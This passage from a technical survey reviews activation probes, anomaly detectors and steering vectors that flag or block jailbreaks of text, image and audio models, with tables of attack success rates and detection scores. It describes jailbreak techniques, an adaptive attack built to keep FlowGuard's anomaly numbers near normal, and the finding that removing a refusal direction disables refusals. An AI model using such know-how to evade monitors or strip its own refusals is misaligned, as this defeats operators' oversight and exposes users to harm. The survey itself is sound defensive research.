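The difference at the final layer is 0.10. HiddenDetect uses all layers from the first to the last where the difference exceeds this value, here layers 3 to 5. It combines their signals by the trapezoidal rule, which averages the signals of each pair of neighbouring layers and adds up the averages. If a new prompt has the signals 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 in these layers, its score is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. HiddenDetect flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

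For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the method selected layers 16 to 29. On FigStep images, a simplified version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 (chance) with only the unselected layers. The selected layers also seem to influence whether the model refuses. When the researchers scaled up these layers' weights by 10%, LLaVA refused 47 harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 33.

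#### When the signal appears

The refusal signal was strong for direct harmful requests, whether they were text alone or came with a matching generated image. It was weaker for text jailbreaks and peaked in a later layer, and it peaked later still for jailbreaks that included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came in a later layer. Jiang and colleagues think the extra processing needed to combine the image with the text delays the model's detection of harm.

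Their comparison suggests that an image alone doesn't weaken the signal, because direct requests with an image still produced a strong one. The weakening seems to require an indirect request, and the image then adds to the delay. A detector's signal is therefore weakest on the attacks most likely to get past the model's own refusals.

#### How well it works

Jiang and colleagues tested three models that take text and images. The XSTest and FigTxt datasets contain only text, while FigImg and MM-SafetyBench include images. The scores are AUROCs.

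| Detector and protected model | XSTest | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| HiddenDetect, CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |
| GradSafe (uses the model's gradients), LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.760 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.649 | 0.784 | 0.721 | 0.854 |

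The near-perfect result on MM-SafetyBench is less impressive than it looks because the safe examples with images came from MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills with questions such as which fruit is next to the plums. A detector could do well just by distinguishing these ordinary questions from the attacks, which follow fixed templates. Some of the unsafe prompts used to choose the layers also follow these templates. XSTest is a harder test because its safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones, but it has no images. HiddenDetect did worse on it than on FigTxt, the other text-only set. This may be partly because the word list includes "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", which could also fit a permitted question about crime.

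The comparison with GPT-4V is also hard to interpret. Its average AUROC was 0.752 when the protected model was LLaVA and 0.674 when it was Qwen-VL. The two scores should have been the same if GPT-4V had judged only the prompts.

Jiang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate at a fixed threshold or a running time. The added computation should be small. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000, converting one activation takes about 262 million operations. Converting activations from fourteen layers would take 3.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the operations a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process one token.

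### Training a classifier for each kind of input

Verma and colleagues use labelled examples instead of refusal words. They look for a layer where an image and its caption, or a recording and its transcript, have similar activations. For each input, they average the activations over all tokens. If $e_i$ is the average for caption $i$ and $l_i$ the average for its image, the score for a layer is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, l_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(e_i, l_j).$$

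The first term is the average similarity of matching pairs, and the second is the average for mismatched pairs. Subtracting the second term is necessary because in some layers even mismatched pairs are very similar. A layer where matching pairs average 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.93 scores only 0.02. A layer where they average 0.80 and 0.50 scores 0.30, because similarity in that layer depends much more on the content.

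The researchers used Molmo-7B for images, LLaMA-Omni 8B for speech and Llama-3.3-70B for text, and trained a separate classifier for each. Layer 22 of 28 scored highest in Molmo-7B on 517 image examples, and layer 21 of 32 scored highest in LLaMA-Omni on 636 recordings with transcripts. Each classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained on activations from the chosen layer.

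The image classifier detected an average of 95.4% of harmful requests across six benchmarks that pair images with text. VLMGuard, trained on the same data, detected 88.7%, and Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate safety model, detected 47.4%. On pictures of encrypted or distorted text, the image classifier's average fell to 79.8%. It detected nearly all requests in rotated or mirrored text but only 0.4% of those in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Verma and colleagues note that the classifier may fail when the underlying model does not understand the input.

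The image results don't include a false positive rate. This is a concern because the training data contained 3,024 harmful examples and only 517 benign ones, which could lead the classifier to flag too many benign inputs.

For speech, the researchers converted text to audio and compared the speech classifier with classifiers that read the original text. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test set | Speech, new classifier | Text, new classifier | Text, Llama Guard 3 |
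|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.0 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.4 | 93.3 | 78.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| SALAD-Bench | 94.2 | 90.2 | 67.0 |
| AdvBench | 98.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 |
| Jigsaw toxicity | 82.0 | 93.2 | 72.2 |

The speech classifier did about as well as the text classifier overall. However, it was 11 percentage points less accurate on the Jigsaw set, the only one of these sets that also includes benign examples. The training and test audio came from the same speech synthesizer, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle accents, background noise or people talking over each other.

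On the text prompts in AdvBench, the classifier added 0.04 seconds to the main model's processing time, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model.

### Transfer between text, images and speech

It would take much less work to train a detector on text, where labels are plentiful, and then use it on photographs and recordings. Verma and colleagues did not test this, because they trained a new classifier for each kind of input. They did test transfer between languages, and a text classifier trained on about half of 73 natural and artificial languages averaged 81.9% accuracy on the rest. This is encouraging, but transfer to images and audio may be harder, because a translation is still text and goes through the same part of the model as the original.

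A probe trained on text can fail on images even at a layer where the activations for images resemble those for their captions. Suppose the probe scores harmful text requests +2 and harmless ones −2, with a threshold of 0. If every score falls by 3 when the same requests arrive as pictures, harmful requests score −1 and harmless ones −5. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags nothing. An operator may therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of input, even if the probe has learned a concept that applies to all of them.

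Jiang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing detection on text and on pictures. Their FigTxt test uses text requests from FigStep, and FigImg presents FigStep requests as pictures. With the same benign examples in both tests, the simplified version of HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.925 on the text and 0.830 on the pictures. The same refusal vector and layers therefore worked for both, but less well for pictures. The prompts are also worded differently in the two tests, so the use of pictures may not explain the whole gap.

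Research on encoders suggests why some concepts could transfer better than others. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, studied CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar vectors. They broke its vectors down into simpler features and measured how much each responded to images and to text. Features for outdoor activities responded to both, while one for repeating visual patterns responded mainly to images and one for strong emotion mainly to text. If this holds in larger models, a probe for weapons might transfer to photographs more easily than one for a threatening tone.

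Yan and colleagues describe most features as shared between images and text, but this result follows partly from their definition. They count a feature as shared if its balance between images and text is within one standard deviation of the average, a range that includes most values in many distributions. They also did not test whether a detector of policy violations transfers between images and text.

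### Comparing predictions with and without the image

FlowGuard, from *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026), looks for unusual changes when a model combines an image with text. It uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer, not its activations, so it can also work with some commercial models whose internals are unavailable.

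The system runs the model three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral request to describe it, and with the original image and text together. This gives three probability distributions, $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$, from which FlowGuard computes four numbers:

$$U_v = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_v),$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm}).$$

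$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and JSD both measure how far apart two distributions are, so $U_v$ is large if adding the image changes the prediction a lot, and $U_t$ is large if adding the user's text does. $R$ measures how well the text-only and image-only predictions agree. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty, so $S$ is positive if combining the inputs makes the model more certain.

For example, suppose the text alone leaves two equally likely first tokens, and so does the image alone. Each distribution then has an entropy of 1 bit. If the combined input gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits and $S$ is +0.53. If the combined input leaves four equally likely tokens, the entropy rises to 2 bits and $S$ is −1. Yeon and colleagues expect entropy to rise in this way when someone shows the model household chemicals and asks what to cook with them,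 because the question suggests food and the picture does not.

An Isolation Forest then decides whether the four numbers are unusual. This algorithm splits the data at random values until each example is on its own. Unusual examples need fewer splits, and the score is

$$s = 2^{-h/c},$$

where $h$ is the average number of splits for the example and $c$ is the number expected for a typical one. A typical example scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many splits scores about 0.71. The system blocks anything above 0.5. Yeon and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ordinary questions about images and no attacks, although about 2,000 questions were enough for nearly the same performance.

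They tested it against nine kinds of attack. These are some of the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench:

| Attack | No defence | FlowGuard | Llama Guard 4 | ECSO | Outlier detector on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many fake dialogue examples (text) | 58.4% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 57.1% | 41.6% |
| FigStep (image) | 84.0% | 7.2% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 39.4% |
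| Image with optimized pixel changes | 51.0% | 6.1% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| Optimized image and text | 96.0% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 52.8% |
| Words encoded as colours (image and text) | 94.8% | 9.1% | 20.2% | 13.9% | 51.6% |

FlowGuard had the lowest attack success rates on the attacks that used both image and text. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model with 12 billion parameters, did better on FigStep and on the text attack. FlowGuard also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model and on GPT-4.1-mini, whose API reveals only the most likely tokens. Averaged across attacks, the success rates were 7.9% on the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.4% on GPT-4.1-mini.

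The last column shows the only test of activations, an outlier detector applied to the model's final layer, which did poorly. This is evidence against detecting violations by looking for any unusual activation at that layer, but it is little evidence about middle layers or about probes trained on labelled violations.

But labelled attacks have a weakness of their own. When Yeon and colleagues trained a neural network on the raw output scores for MM-SafetyBench attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.96 on that benchmark, but only 0.72 and 0.68 on two others. In the same comparison, FlowGuard's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.92 on all three. A detector trained on one collection of attacks may therefore do much worse on the next. (Elsewhere, the researchers report AUROCs above 0.90 for FlowGuard on every attack from the same three benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

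FlowGuard's reported false positive rate was 2.4% across three sets of permitted questions. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because blocking a question lowers accuracy only if the model would have answered it correctly. LLaVA's average accuracy on these sets was about 73%, so the reported drop of 2.4 percentage points would mean that FlowGuard blocked about 3.3% of questions, if it was equally likely to block those LLaVA would get right and wrong. Either rate would be high for a system that refuses everything it flags.

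Running the model three times also takes longer than reading activations from a single run. FlowGuard took 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4.

The researchers also tried an attack designed to keep the four numbers close to normal. Without this constraint, the attack got a harmful answer from the model 94.5% of the time, and the average anomaly score was 0.82. These figures fell to 42.1% and 0.61 with a moderate constraint, and to 6.8% and 0.48 with a strong one. Keeping the numbers close to normal to avoid detection by FlowGuard seems to make this attack much less effective. But these are averages over only four settings, so some individual attacks could still have produced harmful answers while scoring below the threshold.

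### Checking while the model writes

Tang and colleagues found that a model under attack sometimes started to give forbidden instructions, then warned about them or refused to continue. When the researchers allowed longer answers, the refusals tended to come near the end. They suggest that the model recognizes the harm more easily once it has put the picture's content into words.

The system tries to trigger this recognition earlier by inserting a protective prompt into the answer. The prompt consists of four learned vectors, which are inserted as though they were tokens. A logistic-regression linear probe reads the final layer and checks the answer every 16 tokens. If it gives a probability of harm above 0.9, the system inserts the prompt, and the model continues from there.

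The researchers trained the detector and the prompt together, and tested the detector on 400 harmful and 400 benign requests. The false positive rates below are calculated from the detector's precision and recall.

| Model | Violations caught | False positive rate | Benign requests refused, before and after | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.5% | 13.7% | 0.5% → 1.8% | 11% |
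| MiniGPTv2-7B | 94.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% → 14.7% | 9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 9.7% | 1.4% → 4.6% | 9% |

False positives do less harm here than they would with blocking, because a flag only inserts the prompt. The researchers also trained the prompt on benign requests so that the model would usually still answer them normally. Refusals of benign requests rose by only about 1 to 3 percentage points, although these figures come from a different set of questions. Qwen2-VL's score on a test of general visual skills fell from 59.0 to 55.8.

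Frequent checks probably explain many of the false positives. An answer of 256 tokens gets 16 checks, and one high score is enough to flag it. If the checks were independent, a false positive rate of 0.9% per check would produce a rate of about 13.5% per answer. Smoothing the scores, as Cunningham and colleagues do for text, might help, but Tang and colleagues did not try it.

Together, the detector and the protective prompt reduced the average success rate on three benchmarks from 76% to 3% for LLaVA. On images with optimized pixel changes, the rate fell from 94% to 4%. These results do not measure the detector alone. Tang and colleagues did not compare the detector with other detectors or test it on text attacks that use optimized strings of characters.

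### Captions, transcripts and separate safety models

An operator could convert the input to text and use an ordinary text filter instead of monitoring multimodal activations. Verma and colleagues compared a speech classifier with text classifiers, which had the advantage of reading the original words and not a transcript with errors. One text classifier, Llama Guard 3, did slightly better than the speech classifier on two of the six sets and much worse on three. Their own text classifier was better on two sets and slightly worse on four. Since it used a model nearly nine times as large, the results don't settle whether transcription is better. A transcript would also leave out tone of voice and background sounds, which could matter for some policies.

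For images, the nearest comparison is ECSO, which Yeon and colleagues tested. ECSO lets the model answer, then asks it whether the answer is harmful. If so, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again. This worked well against attacks that relied on the image, but hardly at all against the text attack, where replacing the image left the harmful request in place. A system that captioned every image and classified the result could behave differently. Its captions could also easily omit details such as the small print on a label.

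Separate multimodal safety models can examine the original input and be used with any main model. Two recent ones cover text, images, video and audio, and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *OmniGuard* (2025), which is unrelated to the detector of the same name by Verma and colleagues, comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) averaged 86.4% on detecting harmful prompts and 72.9% on detecting harmful responses. None of the activation studies above compares its detector with either model, so it is unclear how much accuracy an operator would lose by choosing an activation detector, which is cheaper to run.

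### Audio and video

There seem to be few activation detectors for audio. When Verma and colleagues published their speech classifier in May 2025, they knew of no earlier model for detecting harmful audio. A newer system, *AEGIS* (2026), addresses jailbreaks of models that take audio. The paper investigates whether a successful attack removes the evidence of harm from the activations or leaves it there without triggering a refusal.

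*AEGIS* trains a separate linear probe at each layer, using the last token of the input, to distinguish harmful inputs that produced unsafe answers from benign inputs that produced safe ones. At each layer, it also converts the activations into word probabilities and adds up the probabilities of words that usually begin a refusal. If the probe can separate the inputs at a layer where refusal words remain unlikely, the activations contain evidence of harm that isn't leading to a refusal. *AEGIS* therefore uses a detector in the middle layers to switch on small safety modules in later ones.

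None of the studies above tests an activation detector on video. The separate safety models do cover video, and the 7-billion-parameter version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* scored 95.9% on XD-Violence and 89.9% on UCF-Crime. But both are collections of violent or criminal footage, and recognizing such footage is a different task from recognizing a request that breaks a policy. An operator could run an image detector on individual frames and a speech detector on the soundtrack, but this would miss violations that depend on the order of events.

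## Steering: changing activations to change behaviour

To steer a model, an operator needs a direction in which to push its activations and has to decide how hard to push. Steering can, for example, make the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. The experiments in this section used text prompts.

### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts that lead to contrasting behaviour. For refusal, one set contains prompts that the model refused and the other contains prompts that it answered. The operator saves the last token's activation at one layer for every prompt, averages each set, and subtracts:

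$$d = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{refused}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{answered}}).$$

Suppose the refused prompts have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the answered prompts have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, 0). The second number varies within each set but has the same average in both, so the subtraction cancels it. If every refused prompt were about weapons and every answered one about cooking, the subtraction would not cancel the subject, and the vector would partly represent weapons.

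To add the direction, the system computes

$$h' = h + \lambda d,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, an answered prompt at (2, 3) moves to (5, 3), the region of the refused ones. To remove a direction, the system subtracts the activation's projection on it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d, \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

This moves a refused prompt at (5, 3) to (0, 3). In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore disable its refusals the same way.

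The operator also has to choose a layer and a strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes picking the layer where steering changes the behaviour best on validation data, then the strength that changes it most while keeping the loss of other abilities within set limits. The operator fixes both before the final test. Many steering studies report the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, which can overstate what one setting chosen in advance would achieve.

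### What constant steering does to permitted requests

The simplest system adds the same vector to every prompt's activations. In the two-dimensional example, this moves a permitted request from (2, 3) to (5, 3) and shifts an attack by the same amount, so the model may refuse both. The vector can also disturb information the model needs for the task.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, measured how much this costs. They applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions and also tested permitted requests from XSTest, which resemble forbidden ones. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

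| Method | Attacks stopped | XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| Constant refusal vector | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 65.0% |
| CAST, which steers only flagged prompts | 80.6% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 84.0% |

The constant vector stopped every attack, but the model also refused nearly every permitted request that looked suspicious. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of vector cut the maths score from 96% to 1%. Weaker steering would presumably do less damage but also stop fewer attacks, so most later methods vary the steering from prompt to prompt.

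### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares each prompt's activation with patterns from malicious prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is zero and the activation does not change.

However, CAST solved none of the maths problems on any of the three models in Sheng and colleagues' tests. They think its rules misclassified the problems as malicious prompts and so triggered refusals. This failure did not show up in the XSTest score, because CAST still answered 90% of those requests. Operators should therefore include ordinary work, such as maths and programming, among the permitted examples used to set the threshold.

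### Choosing the strength for each input

Even if two prompts both need steering, they may not need the same amount. An operator with a linear probe can calculate how far to move each activation. Let the probe's score be $w \cdot h + b$, with higher scores for violations, and let $v$ be the direction of the push. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = w \cdot h + b + \alpha\,(w \cdot v).$$

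Setting this equal to a target score $\tau$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\tau - w \cdot h - b}{w \cdot v}.$$

For example, take $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = -1$ and $h = (2, 1)$. The score starts at $1.2 + 0.8 - 1 = 1.0$. To bring it down to $\tau = -0.5$, the system pushes in the direction $v = -w$. Since $w$ has length 1, $w \cdot v = -1$, and

$$\alpha = \frac{-0.5 - 2 + 1}{-1} = 1.5.$$

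The new activation is $(2, 1) - 1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, -0.2)$. Its score is $0.66 - 0.16 - 1 = -0.5$, as required.

Pushing directly against $w$ gives the shortest shift. If the system pushed along $(-1, 0)$ instead, $w \cdot v$ would be −0.6 and $\alpha$ would be 2.5. That shift would also produce a score of −0.5, but it would move the activation 2.5 units instead of 1.5. The required distance grows without limit as $v$ gets closer to perpendicular to $w$.

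If a prompt already scores −1, the formula gives $\alpha = -0.5$, which would push the prompt towards a violation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule that sets the strength to zero in such cases. Permitted requests that the probe scores correctly then pass through unchanged, and borderline ones get only a small push.

AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to an activation's position along two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that weakens steering, or turns it off, when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the method. This should keep steering from disrupting unfamiliar permitted requests, but an unfamiliar attack could also go unsteered.

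### Leaving benign activations nearly unchanged

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$, which computes a different push for each activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

Sheng and colleagues want $\Delta h$ to be zero for benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector $d$ for malicious ones. They collect the benign activations as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and find its null space, the directions in which none of these activations has a component. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation in those directions, so $PH_b = 0$. They then set $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ and fit $\tilde\Delta$ by least squares so that $\tilde\Delta P h$ is close to $d$ for malicious activations. A penalty on large entries discourages overfitting.

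In an invented example, the benign activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0), a malicious activation is (4, 2), and the refusal vector is (−1, 1). The benign activations never use the second coordinate, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by either benign activation gives zero, and multiplying it by (4, 2) gives (−1, 1), the full refusal vector. A new permitted request at (3, 0.2) gets a push of only (−0.1, 0.1).

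Real benign activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so an exact null space could contain very few directions or none. Sheng and colleagues therefore also include the directions in which benign activations have the smallest components, so the method leaves benign activations nearly, but not exactly, unchanged. The method also depends on the benign examples. It would still push a permitted request with a large component in one of the chosen directions, and it would not push an attack at (4, 0).

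With this constraint, AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks stopped on Qwen2.5-7B from 21% to 97%, while the share of permitted XSTest requests answered fell from 97.2% to 95.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of attacks stopped rose from 25% to 98%, and the share of permitted requests answered fell from 82.0% to 79.2%. Maths scores stayed within two percentage points of the unsteered scores on both models.

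A related method, COAST, sets the angle between the new activation and the steering direction and keeps the activation's length unchanged. Among the activations that meet these conditions, it chooses the one that changes other features least. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) formulates this as an optimization problem in which a matrix estimated from reference activations determines how much each change counts.

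### Why a direction that predicts a behaviour need not control it

The minimal-shift formula guarantees a new probe score but may not change the model's behaviour. We can't use the probe to check whether steering worked, because the shift lowers its score whatever the model then writes.

Suppose one number in a model's activation records whether a name is unfamiliar, and another determines whether the model starts its answer with a refusal. If the model invents answers about unfamiliar names and no others, a probe could predict invented answers perfectly from the first number. But changing that number would not affect the answer if the later layers that produce the refusal used only the second number.

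#### A test on false answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering could correct hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact). They used 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations for correct and false answers at the layer where a probe worked best. They then added or subtracted this difference at the last token of the prompt, at three strengths each. None of the 42 combinations turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

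They suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that steering at one token and one layer may be too limited. A third possibility is that the models did not know the answers. Pythia-160M got only 9.6% of the questions right, and steering along a single direction is unlikely to supply a missing fact. The test also didn't count a refusal as a success, although a refusal would be better than a false answer.

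The lack of corrections calls for some caution, because Roy and colleagues also report none when the models chose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Random sampling would normally make some wrong answers right by chance, even without steering, so the scoring and the intervention are worth checking in a replication. The probes were also weak detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five larger models, the probability the model assigned to its answer was a better predictor of correctness than the probe. The result is therefore good evidence against assuming that a probe direction will correct errors, but weaker evidence that no direction could.

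#### When the detector is nearly perfect

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar problem even though their detector was much better. They asked about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.0, but adding the difference between the two sets' average activations made the model refuse less often. The paper is a company preprint with small samples, mostly on Gemma 2 2B.

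They also built directions from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for every word the model can produce. Their refusal direction favours words such as "cannot" over words such as "Yes". A second direction, which favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", separated real questions from fake ones almost perfectly. The angle between the two directions was about 83° (cosine 0.12), so pushing the activation 10 units along the second direction moves it only 1.2 units along the refusal direction.

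Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detecting direction 15° towards the refusal direction. Steering along the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 more plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The researchers compared these results only with those of the unsteered model. In a preliminary test with 20 fake questions, the model refused 85% when steered along the unrotated direction and 90% when steered along the rotated one. That is a difference of one question, so the benefit of the rotation is uncertain.

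For output format, a single direction separated cases in which the model wrapped its answer in code-formatting marks from cases in which it didn't, and adding the same direction to the activations removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The angle between separately built directions was no guide to which behaviours could be steered, so an operator has to test each behaviour by trying to steer it.

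#### What differs when steering works

The successful experiments steered models to refuse, which is easier than steering them to correct an error, as Roy and colleagues' test required. To correct an error, a model has to produce a particular fact rather than just choose a different kind of answer. Steering at one token and one layer can be enough to cause a refusal, and the multi-category method described in the next part stops many harmful requests this way.

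The examples used to compute a steering direction also matter. Sheng and colleagues' refusal vector contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, so it reflects what the model does next. Galeone and colleagues' data-driven direction contrasts real questions with fake ones, so it reflects a difference in the input. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) supports this distinction. Across its tasks, the best vectors came from activations that reflected what the model was about to do, rather than activations where the desired answer merely appeared.

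A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction will steer the model. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), one probe predicted an agent's eagerness to use tools and another predicted its attitude to risk, each explaining 79% of the variation. Steering with the tool-use direction made the agent act more on its own initiative, with an effect size of 0.39. The risk direction had no effect at best and otherwise produced reductions.

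Changing some behaviours may require steering along several directions at once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether steering could change how errors spread through a model's written reasoning. Across 11,556 generations, steering along a probe's direction worked no better than steering along random directions. Steering along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases of one type but had little effect on other cases.

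It may be possible to train a probe that better serves as both a monitor and a steering vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identifies the directions at each layer that have the largest effects on later computation, then restricts the probe to them. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially and often matched steering with a difference of averages. An operator could also keep the more accurate probe for monitoring and use a separate vector for steering.

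### Requests that involve several kinds of harm

A request can break several clauses of a policy at once. Asking how to steal someone's identity using their email address and phone number, for example, involves both privacy and financial fraud. Steering along a direction for only one of these may leave the other unaddressed. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAM-Steer, a method that gives each category its own direction and combines the directions for each prompt.

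For each category $k$, the system stores the average activation of safe prompts, $s_k$, and of unsafe prompts in that category, $u_k$, both scaled to length 1. The category's direction runs from the unsafe average to the safe one. If $z$ is a new prompt's activation, also scaled to length 1, the system computes

$$m_k = z \cdot u_k - z \cdot s_k,$$

which is larger if the prompt resembles the unsafe examples more than the safe ones. It converts $m_k$ into a risk score $c_k$ between 0 and 1. The score is 0 for values below the 95th percentile of safe prompts and 1 for values above the median of unsafe prompts in the category, with a straight line in between.

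The system then adds up the category directions, weighted by their risk scores, after removing the part of each that points along $z$. Scaled to length 1, the sum gives a direction $q$ perpendicular to $z$. Finally, the system rotates the activation towards $q$ without changing its length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; z + \sin\theta\; q), \qquad \theta = \max_k c_k \cdot \frac{\sum_k c_k \phi_k}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

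Here $\phi_k$ is the largest angle allowed for category $k$. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 22.5° for privacy and 37.5° for financial harm. Suppose the identity-theft request has risk scores of 0.8 for privacy, 0.6 for financial harm and 0 for everything else. The weighted average of the two angles is about 28.9°, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a rotation of about 23°. If every score is 0, the activation doesn't change.

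It is not obvious why this should lead to refusals, because the category directions point towards safe prompts, while Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as stopped if the model gives a valid, safe response that doesn't carry out the harmful request, so the rotation may work partly by making the model lose track of the request.

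They tested seven categories, with 200 harmful prompts in each, and a separate set of 628 prompts that each involved two to five categories. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Harmful prompts stopped | Multi-category prompts stopped | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.4% | 76.1% | 94.5% |
| Constant steering | 87.1% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| CAST | 69.1% | 58.9% | 97.5% |
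| AdaSteer | 79.4% | 73.9% | 98.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 77.1% | 72.9% | 99.0% |
| CAM-Steer | 92.7% | 87.7% | 96.0% |

CAM-Steer stopped the largest number of harmful prompts, although AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and CAST answered slightly more permitted ones. On the multi-category prompts, it led constant steering by less than two percentage points, and it averaged 87.0% over three runs with different training examples. Its main advantage over constant steering on these prompts is that it refuses far fewer permitted requests.

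The gains were smaller on models that already refused more. The share of harmful prompts stopped rose from 86.4% to 93.8% on Qwen3-8B and from 94.4% to 97.5% on Gemma-2-9B. None of the three models did worse on tests of maths, general knowledge, programming or following instructions. On Gemma, the system steered 16% of the prompts in these tests, but usually weakly.

Using separate categories seems to help. Using a single detector and direction for all harms lowered the share of prompts stopped on Llama from 92.7% to 87.9%, and using only the direction for the highest-risk category lowered it to 90.6%. Rotation mattered less, since replacing it with an added vector that moved the activation the same distance still stopped 90.4%.

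An operator who adds a clause to a policy would probably need to add a direction for it. CAM-Steer raised the share of prompts stopped on Qwen3-8B only from 94.1% to 95.6% for seven kinds of harm it had no directions for. New directions may not need much data, since ten unsafe examples per category worked about as well as 200 on this model. Setting the risk scores and angles took another 50 unsafe examples per category.

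AlphaSteer's results vary greatly between the two studies. Sheng and colleagues report that it stopped 97% of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B, 77 percentage points more than the model stopped without steering. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with a partly different set of attacks, it stopped 62%, which was 14 points fewer than the unsteered model. CAM-Steer, which had a separate direction for each kind of attack, stopped 82%. Each team had to set up the rival methods it compared with its own, and the newer model refused far more attacks without steering. Even so, with results this different, AlphaSteer needs testing on the operator's own model and traffic before it steers any answers.

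## Steering models that take images and audio

The steering vectors so far came from text prompts and changed the answers to text prompts. An operator could build new vectors for images and recordings, but forbidden images with matching questions are much harder to collect than forbidden sentences.

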